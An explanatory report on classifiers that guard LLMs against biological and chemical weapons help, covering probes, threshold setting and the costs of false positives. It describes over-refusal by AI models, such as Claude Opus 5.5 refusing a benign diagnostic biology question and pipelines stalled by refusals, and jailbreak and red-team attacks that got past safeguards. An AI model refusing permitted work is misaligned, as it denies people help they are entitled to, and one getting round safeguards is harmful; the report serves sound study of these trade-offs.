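# False positives and coverage gaps in the classifiers that guard biology and chemistry knowledge

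## What these classifiers do and the two ways they can be wrong

A safeguard classifier is an automated system that checks what passes between a large language model and its user, and blocks or reroutes content that the developer has restricted. AI developers use these classifiers to stop their models from helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Much of the knowledge involved is also used in medicine, research and teaching, so the classifiers block some legitimate requests from students, doctors and vaccine researchers and let some dangerous requests through. Reducing one kind of error in a given classifier usually increases the other.

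*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the design that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, still follows. Anthropic writes a constitution, a list of rules on what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then generates many requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. The classifier scores each new text, and the system blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold.

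### Where the classifier sits

The simplest place to put a classifier is on the request, where it reads the user's message before the model starts to answer. Another classifier can read the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway. Anthropic's 2025 system used both, but each checked only its own half of the conversation. Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then keeps checking the growing answer alongside the request, one batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

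Testers then attacked both systems. An attack counted as a serious failure if it alone drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The older pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half as high, though two failures are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. It also cost about 50% more to run.

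A classifier can also sit inside the model. A linear probe works on activations, the numbers that the model computes at each token on the way to the next one, and turns them into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the vector of activations at the current token, W is a set of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training fits W and b to labelled examples. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. A single odd token can raise the score, so Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over a sliding window of tokens during training so that the probe learns to respond only when the signal lasts.

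Their final system runs these parts in sequence. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks suspicious to a second stage, where a probe and a separate classifier model assess it together. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one leads only to a second look. The whole system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with the 0.38% the team reports for its predecessor. Both figures include conversations unrelated to biology, so neither measures how often biologists get blocked.

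### A block and a refusal

A model can also refuse by itself, because safety training teaches it to decline certain requests. That refusal is part of the model's answer, whereas a classifier acts from outside the model and may block it halfway through a full reply.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts (requests built to get past safeguards). The model blocked 14% of them on its own, and the system refused over 95% with the classifiers in place. Patient human attackers could still get through. In a public trial in February 2025, the system held for five days, after which four participants got it to answer all eight forbidden questions, out of 339 who had got past at least one.

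The classifier is separate from the model, so a developer can loosen, retrain or switch off the classifier without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one set of model weights under two names. Fable is available to the general public with strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available to vetted people and organisations with looser ones.

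The separation also means that over-refusal, the failure to answer legitimate requests, can come from either the model or the classifiers, and the rate for one can't be inferred from the rate for the other. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 itself rarely over-refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But a biologist who uses the public version is also subject to the classifiers, which still block most biology research tasks in the newer Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When they block a request, Opus 5, a model with weaker biological capabilities, answers instead.

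### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 requests about biology reach a model in a day, and that an all-knowing observer has sorted them. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of request | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 950 | 38 | 912 |
| Hazardous, inside the restricted category | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Hazardous, outside the restricted category | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 74 | 926 |

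The 38 legitimate requests that the classifier blocked are false positives. They make up 4% of the legitimate requests but more than half of everything blocked. The four restricted requests that it let through are false negatives. Recall is the share of restricted requests that the classifier catches, which here is 36 out of 40, or 90%.

Recall leaves out the third row. Those ten requests seek hazardous knowledge that the written rules do not restrict, so a classifier that applies the rules perfectly will still let them through. Coverage is the share of all hazardous knowledge that the rules restrict and the classifier catches in practice. If each request represents an equal share of that knowledge, coverage in the example is 36 out of 50, or 72%. The remaining 14 requests are the coverage gap, and ten of them are there because the rules do not restrict them. A developer could therefore truthfully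 report 90% recall while more than a quarter of the hazardous requests get through.

The developer can move the threshold, which is the score above which the classifier blocks, or rewrite the rules. A higher threshold might cut the false positives from 38 to 10 and the catches from 36 to 30, which would lower recall to 75% and coverage to 60%. Adding the ten unrestricted requests to the category would raise the maximum possible coverage, but it would also put legitimate questions on the same subjects at risk of being blocked.

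### Why a request does not show its purpose

The table puts every request in a single row, but a real request can be both legitimate and hazardous, because much of biology is dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial work and the making of weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A blanket rule against growing pathogens or isolating toxins would have caught both projects.

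Often only the purpose separates such work from weapons work, and the text of a request may not reveal that purpose. People with bad intentions have good reason to write like researchers, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors do so. Honest researchers can't prove their intentions through wording alone, because a dishonest person could write the same request.

Events in 2026 showed that the wording of a request does little to settle whether its purpose is harmful. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. One of them had asked for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic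 Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the company's classifiers flagged the request and that the user had ties to a military research institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that such users rarely ask for a weapon outright.

Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers meant harm, even with access to their requests and time to investigate. It closed the accounts because the users combined sensitive research with attempts at concealment, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The decision therefore rested partly on evidence from the users' conduct, not just the scientific content of their requests. A classifier that judges a single exchange lacks that evidence. If a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker send it the same words, it must give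 both the same score, so no threshold can let one through and stop the other.

This ambiguity also affects what developers count as an error. Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean that the classifier fired on content outside its scope, and the scope of Fable 5's biology classifier includes dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. If a virologist's legitimate professional question triggers the classifier, that is a false positive in the ordinary sense but not under Anthropic's definition. A developer's own false-positive figure can therefore be much lower than the number of legitimate users it turns away.

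Anthropic deliberately blocks some content that is very probably benign because it lies near the boundary of what is restricted. The company calls this content a safety margin. It counts these blocks as false positives and expects some of them to remain.

### Two capability levels and the case for release

How much protection a model needs depends on how much it could help an attacker. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model, use two levels for chemical and biological weapons.

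A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain an existing type of weapon and deploy it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon could use the model, from design through deployment, in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

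Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. It treats Opus 5, the fallback model for blocked biology requests, the same way, so that model also needs protection. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. But it kept the expanded safeguards on dual-use research biology that it had chosen for the previous model, Mythos 5.

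The CB-2 threshold is not sharp. MCNAIR's independent review of the public evidence points out that most of the judgement rests on exercises in which experts and non-experts try to plan an attack with the model's help. The results depend on who takes part and how they score the model. For example, of the chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two put it on a level with a knowledgeable colleague and a third gave it zero. The definition has also changed, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes from the previous edition. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the newest model, Mythos 5.2, does not reach CB-2, but asked what result would have counted as reaching it.

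The case for releasing such a model to the public depends heavily on the classifiers. Anthropic puts them first among the protections that it believes make catastrophic risk from CB-1 capabilities "low, but still not negligible", and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the biology and cybersecurity safeguards with making it possible to offer Fable to all users. The case is weaker when the classifiers are off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month lapse of this kind in the same Risk Report in which it downgraded its February verdict.

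A classifier can only support that case for the content it covers, and developers do not try to cover everything. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that some bioweapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that "We're not trying to block every single one of those misuses" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). The company wanted to target the worst misuses narrowly and to avoid making Claude less useful to legitimate customers than its rivals.

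A year later Anthropic took the opposite approach, launching Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, which it has since narrowed. Help Net Security reported that in early testing of Fable 5.2 in November 2026, biology blocks fell by about 40% from the previous version, and that the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the company is right, many of the earlier blocks added little protection, and a better classifier can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. But even a better classifier can't distinguish between two people who send the same words. Do the harms of false positives force developers to leave gaps in coverage, or do developers choose to leave them?

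## What a false positive costs, and who pays

A false positive may delay a student by a few minutes, or it may delay a public health team during an outbreak. Developers need to estimate this harm to decide how much to block, but most of the published evidence comes from single cases. Most of the people affected have no say in where the developer sets the threshold.

### Public health

The most serious reported case dates from a hantavirus outbreak in spring 2026, which the Wall Street Journal mentioned in a July investigation into chatbots and biological weapons. According to Digital Trends' summary of the investigation, Claude's restrictions "reportedly interfered with" researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, who were trying to work with information about a pathogen. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, but the Andes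 strain can pass from person to person, and it did so aboard a cruise ship, the MV Hondius. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reported 12 confirmed cases, one probable case and three deaths.

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* went further and said that Claude had blocked the researchers. Interference could mean a few refused questions in a day's work, whereas a block could mean that the researchers had to do the job without Claude. Neither outlet named the model, said how many researchers were involved, described what they had asked or included a reply from Anthropic. In response to a New York Times report on similar risks, Anthropic did say that it applies strict thresholds to dangerous biology requests even if that means blocking some legitimate ones, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

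No published evidence shows that the restrictions changed the course of the outbreak. The CDC had larger problems, as the Los Angeles Times' *'The CDC is not even a player.'* (2026) reported. Tests identified hantavirus on 2 May, but the agency did not alert US doctors until late on 8 May. The newspaper also reported layoffs of CDC scientists and the US withdrawal from World Health Organization agreements. Experts thought the outbreak had stayed small because hantavirus does not spread easily. An hour lost to a refused question probably mattered little in this outbreak, but it could matter much more with a virus that spreads like measles.

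### Laboratory research

In September 2026 the researcher Bede Constantinides published a small test, *Asking open models about molecular biology*, on his website, bede.im. It used a question from his colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, about clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find out which microbes are present. Because most of that material is usually human, laboratories can use selective lysis, which bursts the human cells so that their DNA can be removed before sequencing. Quick wanted to know how one such method, based on the soap-like compound saponin, works and why it works best in salty conditions.

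Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or modify them. Quick graded the answers:

| Model | Best grade | Cost of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | $2.15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% | $0.36 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 70% | $0.07 |
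| Claude Opus 5.5 | refused | $0.02 |

This is an anecdote based on one prompt and one grader, who had written the question himself, and the post does not mention blind grading. The ranking of the models that answered means little, since the same DeepSeek model scored only 60% at a lower effort setting. But the refusal is hard to defend as correct, because the question was about diagnosing infections and the older Claude model answered it.

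Constantinides also complains that the safeguards are erratic. In one week, he writes, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short genetic sequence of a fixed length, and one of the first concepts genomics students learn) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. If his experience is typical, the safeguards cause a problem that a refusal rate doesn't measure. Researchers can't plan around a topic being blocked only on some days, as they could if it were always blocked.

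### Automated pipelines

A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or look the answer up, but software that calls a model at each stage of a longer job may not be able to. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that a refusal in a protein-design pipeline ends the run rather than making the result slightly worse.

Small error rates therefore add up. If a classifier wrongly blocks each step with probability *f*, and the blocks are independent of one another, the chance that a run of *n* steps finishes is

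(1 − *f*)ⁿ

At the 4% false-positive rate from the invented example in the previous section, a run of eight steps would finish 72% of the time and a run of 50 steps only 13%. These figures assume that blocks are independent, which is unlikely because the steps of one project share a subject and a vocabulary. Some projects would probably fail nearly every time while others ran without trouble. A pipeline can also avoid the problem if its designers have set it up to send blocked steps to another model.

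The best-known example of stalled pipelines is weaker evidence than it appears. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could operate specialised protein-design software. They split a design project into one planning task and eight practical steps, and gave each model ten attempts at each. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier result from this benchmark, in which three of six models refused every task. In the September 2026 paper, seven of 15 models refused every task, all of them from Anthropic or OpenAI. Cai and colleagues attribute the refusals to content filtering.

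But the project was to design a variant of a viral protein with enhanced pathogenic properties. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, withheld the name of the virus because it considered the details hazardous. Developers who restrict dangerous virology would want their systems to refuse such a request, so few people would call these refusals false positives. The seven models also refused the most ordinary steps, such as finding a published protein structure or choosing suitable software, and vaccine designers take those steps too. ABLE doesn't include a harmless version of the project for comparison, so it can't show how often a vaccine designer would get the same refusals.

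The benchmark gives a rough idea of how much help a user loses when a model refuses. Cai and colleagues gave three of the tasks to 11 experts. In planning, the experts averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best models scored about 0.9. In running the design software, the experts scored 0.86, matching the best of the models that reliably completed their attempts. An experienced protein designer who loses access to a model may therefore lose more help with planning than with running the software, although the experts had only an hour to write their plans and might have done better with more time.

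### Commercial cost

Developers lose business when false positives lead customers to give up on a product or choose a rival's. The Wall Street Journal's investigation suggests that this risk affects how much they block. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI executives were reluctant to make the company's models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives told staff the models should not say "no" too often.

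Neither summary of the investigation mentions revenue as the reason, but OpenAI also sells to the people it was reluctant to block. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, drug discovery and medical research, which OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* presents as a way to develop new therapies. Concern for health researchers and concern for sales would lead to the same instruction to staff, so the reports aren't enough to tell the two motives apart. Anthropic had similar concerns when it launched Opus 4 and wanted to keep Claude as useful to legitimate customers as rival models were.

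Answering more questions also carried risks. The Decoder reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025, and that some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's safety measures have since grown "significantly stronger". The reports show that OpenAI, while under pressure to avoid false positives, was also letting through answers it did not want to give, but they do not establish how many of those answers came from a deliberate choice to refuse less and how many from safeguards that failed.

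No developer has published how many customers it has lost to biology blocks. Lost revenue is also an incomplete measure of the harm, because it reflects only the users who can take their business elsewhere. A drug company can complain, threaten to leave or apply for verified access, but a student has much less influence, and a patient whose diagnosis depends on a blocked researcher is not a customer.

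### Cost to safety itself

Researchers who get blocked can try another model, and they will usually find one that answers. When Weidener and colleagues sent the same 141 biology prompts to 19 models in May 2026, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Researchers have found that Chinese open-weight models are cheap and that users can customise them in ways that would remove their safeguards, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. If blocks drive people to such models, false positives could weaken the protection that classifiers are supposed to provide.

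There is little evidence that people actually switch models. Constantinides advises researchers whose field Anthropic's classifier flags as risky to find a backup model, and his own test shows how easily they could, but he publishes no figures on how many colleagues have followed his advice. The accounts that Anthropic closed in September suggest that some people will go to some trouble to keep using Claude even when less restrictive models are available. Their users worked through US proxies and tried to evade identification and regional blocks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*.

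Users might stay with a model that blocks them if the alternatives are worse, but the evidence on this is mixed. The four open-weight models in ABLE did worse than the best closed models on most tasks, especially long ones that involved using software. Constantinides tested four newer open-weight models on a question that mainly required reading and explaining research, and three of them matched or beat Opus 5 at their best settings. An attacker willing to switch loses only the difference in capability between the blocked model and the best unguarded one. If that difference shrinks, each block provides less protection, but an honest researcher still loses time to it.

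If an honest researcher switches models, any harm to safety would be indirect. Anthropic found the suspicious accounts partly through their users' behaviour, and it can't observe people who have moved to a model running on their own computers. Laboratories that build their work around open-weight models also give developers a reason to keep those models permissive. Blocks that slow the development of vaccines and diagnostic tests could weaken the defences that would limit an attack. These effects are all plausible, but nobody has published an estimate of their size.

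### Whether the costs are worth paying

An anonymous biologist made the critics' case most fully in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post on the blog Cremieux. Fable 5 had already launched with its broad biology block, and the biologist feared that governments would require the same restrictions in every new model, leaving people unable to ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, sponsored the post, and the biologist draws on two of the company's essays.

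The biologist's main argument is that all technology can serve good and bad ends, so anyone who wants to restrict one should show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. The biologist argues that Anthropic has not shown this, and that outsiders can't check its evidence because the company does not publish the contents of its tests for biological risk. Within an hour of examining a bioinformatics benchmark that Anthropic does share, the biologist found apparent errors, including a question about a human organ that came with mouse data. Such errors give some reason to doubt that the private tests were made carefully, but they do not show that those tests are wrong. The complaint about secrecy is harder to resolve, because publishing the tests in full could itself spread hazardous information.

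A second argument is that intelligence alone does not get people far in biology. Progress depends on slow experiments, so a cleverer model can't suddenly produce a cure or a weapon, and society will have time to respond as capabilities grow. But if experiments limit progress, a model helps an attacker less and a blocked researcher also loses less. The biologist still believes that frontier models could save millions of lives, in which case their help must be valuable to someone. To argue for fewer blocks, critics need to show that models help honest researchers more than they help attackers, and the post does not make that comparison.

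Safeguards that attackers can defeat strengthen the critics' case. Researchers at Cisco attacked 15 models from five developers and succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, The Next Web reported. Honest researchers have less reason to attack a safeguard, and they risk losing their accounts if they do. A weak safeguard may therefore mostly hinder them, while persistent attackers get through. The biologist also argues that Chinese models limit what American restrictions can achieve, and estimates that the restrictions would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year.

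Developers reply that a false negative could do far more harm than a false positive. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) stresses that the effects of a biological attack could spread far beyond its target. Most false positives take up minutes or hours of someone's time, while a pandemic could kill millions of people, so preventing even one could justify blocking a very large number of questions. On this view, waiting for clear evidence of harm is also a mistake, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

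How much to block depends on more than how severe a pandemic could be. A classifier prevents a catastrophe only if the attacker would have succeeded with the model's help and failed without it. Ynetnews reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected claims that the answers described by the New York Times could enable a real attack. If they are right, blocking those answers would have prevented little harm, although more capable models could give more dangerous ones. False positives can also do serious harm, since a refusal that delays work on a vaccine during a pandemic could lead to deaths. If severity alone were enough, it would justify permanently blocking all of biology, which no major developer has proposed.

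A proper comparison would need figures that nobody has published. Developers could supply some from their own records, such as how many blocked users rephrase their question, give up or cancel their subscription. Surveys of laboratories could show how much time researchers lose and which models they turn to instead. The harm to health would be much harder to trace, because a late diagnosis or a delayed vaccine has many causes. Nobody has counted the projects that researchers never began because they expected a refusal, and developers' records would not include them.

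## How a threshold is chosen when harmful requests are rare

A developer has to choose a threshold even without good figures for the harm that each kind of error does. One way is to estimate those harms and block a request whenever blocking has the lower expected harm. Another is to set a limit on false positives and catch as many harmful requests as possible within it. The rarity of harmful requests affects both methods, because when they are rare enough, a classifier that wrongly blocks well under 1% of legitimate requests can still be wrong in more than 99% of its blocks.

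### Putting a cost on each error

Suppose that a classifier reads a request and estimates the probability *p* that it is harmful. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking does damage only if the request is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Letting the request through does damage only if it is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

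(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the classifier should block any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it should block any request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) illustrates the rule with credit cards. A bank can sensibly refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it far more than an annoyed customer. The cost of a missed fraud depends on the size of the payment, so the best threshold differs from one payment to the next. The harm from a missed biology request also varies. Missing a request about a pathogen that spreads between people could do much more harm than missing one about a poison,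 and a developer that uses one threshold for both is relying on an average of those harms.

If a miss is a million times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking falls to about a one-in-a-million chance that a request is harmful. If one biology request in 100,000 is harmful, the average request is already ten times over that threshold before the classifier evaluates it.

A second form of the rule shows how much the text would have to change that starting point. Efendi, Dulek and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*, derive it in a review of detection theory. The classifier should block when

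P(text | harmful) / P(text | legitimate) > (c_FP / c_FN) × (share legitimate / share harmful)

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the text is of harmful requests than of legitimate ones. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is about 0.1, so the classifier lets a request through only if its text is at least ten times as typical of legitimate requests as of harmful ones. A question about photosynthesis might pass, but a question about growing a virus probably would not. Where legitimate and harmful requests use much the same vocabulary, a classifier that follows this rule blocks nearly all of them.

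Anthropic reasoned this way when it accepted many false positives from Fable 5's broad biology block, though it gave no figure for the harm from either kind of error.

### What a higher threshold assumes

A developer that blocks less must be assuming, implicitly or explicitly, that a missed harmful request does less expected harm. That expected harm is the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that this particular answer causes one that would not otherwise have happened. The developer may therefore take pandemics just as seriously but think that chance is smaller.

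The threshold depends heavily on the chance that a missed answer leads to a catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a catastrophe is as bad as ten billion wrong blocks, and one missed answer in ten million leads to a catastrophe, then a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong blocks. The threshold rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the classifier would now block only text that is at least 100 times as typical of attackers as of legitimate users.

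A developer can give several reasons for thinking that a harmful request the classifier misses is unlikely to lead to harm. The model may refuse by itself, staff may notice the account, the attacker still has to do difficult laboratory work, and the answer may add little to what a textbook offers. Each of these reasons could be wrong, and the last gets weaker as models improve. They also depend on one another. For example, a developer that relaxes its classifier because it trusts its account monitoring has to check that the monitoring doesn't depend on the classifier's flags.

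Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that doubling the rate of harmful requests has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss or halving the cost of a false positive. Although the formula is exact, its three inputs are little better than guesses, and their errors can multiply. A developer that is unsure of the rate by a factor of 10, the cost of a false positive by a factor of 10 and the cost of a miss by a factor of 100 could set the threshold wrong by a factor of 10,000.

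A developer should set a lower threshold, and so block more requests, when a false positive does less harm to the user. If blocked users get an answer from a weaker fallback model, and so lose only a tenth as much as they would from a refusal, the threshold falls to about a tenth of its previous value.

Anthropic's two-stage systems can use a low threshold at the first stage because a false alarm there leads only to a second check. In one version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attack examples from their own testing. This sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage, which would be far too much if every flag meant a refusal.

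### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule requires the real probability that a request is harmful, and a classifier's score may be far from it. The score reflects the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the training data. Developers usually make the proportion of harmful examples much higher than in real traffic, because a classifier trained on one harmful example in 100,000 would have little to learn from.

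Elkan shows how to correct a classifier's scores when harmful requests are rarer in real traffic than in the training data. Suppose that half the training examples were harmful and the classifier gives a new request a score of 0.99. In the training mix, that means odds of 99 to 1 that the request is harmful. In traffic where only one request in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 99,999, or about one in a thousand, so the request is almost certainly legitimate.

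The correction works only if the harmful and legitimate examples in training resemble real harmful and legitimate requests. A developer that generates its training data with a model, as Anthropic does, has reason to doubt that either set does. Ling and Sheng describe an alternative method that tries many thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one whose errors do the least total harm. The scores then only have to rank requests in the right order. The developer still needs to decide how harmful each kind of error is, and the labelled examples still need to resemble real traffic.

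Google DeepMind chose thresholds in roughly this way for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined the false-positive rate and the miss rate into a weighted error and picked the threshold that minimized it. They gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic unrelated to cybersecurity.

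That weighting may look as if the team cared more about annoyed users than about attacks, but it is what the cost rule recommends when attacks are rare. The expected cost per request is

(share legitimate × c_FP × false-positive rate) + (share harmful × c_FN × miss rate)

If one request in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the false-positive rate should get about 100 times the weight of the miss rate. So a developer can consider a miss far worse than a wrong block and still spend most of its effort on avoiding wrong blocks.

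Kramár and colleagues also tried using two thresholds instead of one. Their system allowed requests that the probe scored below the lower threshold, blocked those above the upper one, and asked a language model about the rest. It consulted the language model on about 8% of requests and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

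### Fixing a budget for false positives

A developer may not want to put a price on a pandemic, or may have no idea how many of its users are attackers. It can then fix a budget, such as one wrong block in every 1,000 legitimate conversations, and choose the classifier and threshold that catch the most harmful requests without exceeding it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson rule:

maximise recall, subject to: false-positive rate ≤ α

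Here α is the budget. The rule requires no estimate of the base rate (the share of requests that are harmful) or of the harm a miss would cause.

The ideal classifier has the same form under both rules, and only the choice of cut-off differs. Efendi and colleagues set out the standard proof that the best possible classifier under a budget also blocks whatever has a likelihood ratio above some cut-off. Every budget therefore implies a weight on misses, even if the developer never works it out.

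Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared several of the company's classifiers by setting each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They then measured which classifier stopped the most attacks. Using the same refusal rate makes the comparison fair, since any classifier can stop more attacks by refusing more of everything. The 0.1% rate was a research setting, and the paper doesn't give a limit that Anthropic had promised to stay within in production.

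### The ROC curve and the limit set by overlap

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between a classifier's recall and its false-positive rate at every threshold. Both rates rise from 0%, when the threshold is so high that the classifier blocks nothing, to 100%, when it is so low that the classifier blocks everything. Random guessing would produce a straight diagonal line between these extremes, while a better classifier's curve bends towards the corner where recall is high and the false-positive rate is low. A developer can move along the curve by changing the threshold, but needs a better classifier or more information to raise the curve.

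The shape of the curve depends on how much the scores of legitimate and harmful requests overlap. The table uses invented classifiers whose scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of request. The gap is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The last column applies the earlier rule for weighing misses against wrong blocks, assuming that one request in 100,000 is harmful and that a miss is a million times as bad as a wrong block.

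| Gap | Recall with a 0.05% budget | Recall with a 0.38% budget | Legitimate requests blocked under the cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 96% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 56% |
| 3 | 39% | 63% | 23% |
| 4 | 76% | 91% | 8% |

With a gap of 1, a developer that treats a miss as a million times worse than a wrong block will block almost everyone, while one that sets a strict limit on wrong blocks will catch almost nothing. Even with a gap of 4, the first developer blocks one legitimate request in 13. The two could be using the same classifier and differ only in how bad they assume a miss is. At a gap of 4, limiting wrong blocks to 0.05% of legitimate requests is the right choice only if a miss is about 570 times as bad as a wrong block. A limit of 0.38% assumes a miss is about 6,900 times as bad.

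Training can widen the gap only so far, because some legitimate and harmful requests use the same words. Suppose that a fifth of harmful requests are worded identically to a type of routine question that makes up 1% of legitimate traffic, and that the classifier separates everything else perfectly. If the false-positive rate is capped at 0.05%, the classifier can block only one in 20 of these routine questions. Since they all get the same score, it would have to choose at random, and it would catch only one in 20 of the harmful requests with the same wording. Recall therefore can't exceed 81%. To catch the rest, the developer would have to block every question of that type and accept a false-positive rate of 1%.

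### Ten million conversations

In a larger invented example, a model has 10 million conversations, 100 of them are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of those. The two false-positive rates are the shares of production traffic that Anthropic reported flagging with an earlier and a later system.

| | False-positive rate of 0.38% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 95 | 95 |
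| Harmful conversations missed | 5 | 5 |
| Legitimate conversations blocked | about 38,000 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.25% | 1.9% |

Precision, the share of blocks that stop a harmful conversation, is one in 400 at the higher rate and about one in 54 at the lower rate. For half the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one legitimate conversation in 100,000.

When precision is low, a block is weak evidence against the person who triggered it. A developer that suspended every blocked account would mostly suspend honest users, and staff who reviewed the blocked conversations by hand would read hundreds of harmless ones for each real threat.

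A threshold can be right even when precision is low. Blocking 400 honest users to stop one attacker is justified if a miss does more harm than 400 wrong blocks, and many people would say it does when the attacker wants a biological weapon. Precision is also an average over all blocks, including the easy ones. To decide whether to lower the threshold, the developer needs to know how many more honest users would be blocked for each additional attacker caught.

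With a false-positive limit of 0.05%, the classifier with a gap of 4 catches 76 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly blocks 5,000 harmless ones, or about 66 for each catch. Lowering the threshold until it wrongly blocks 0.38% catches 15 more harmful conversations but adds 33,000 wrong blocks, or about 2,200 for each extra catch. In the ten-million table, recall stays at 95% while false positives fall by 87%. A developer would need a better classifier to achieve this, because moving the threshold of a single classifier can't do it.

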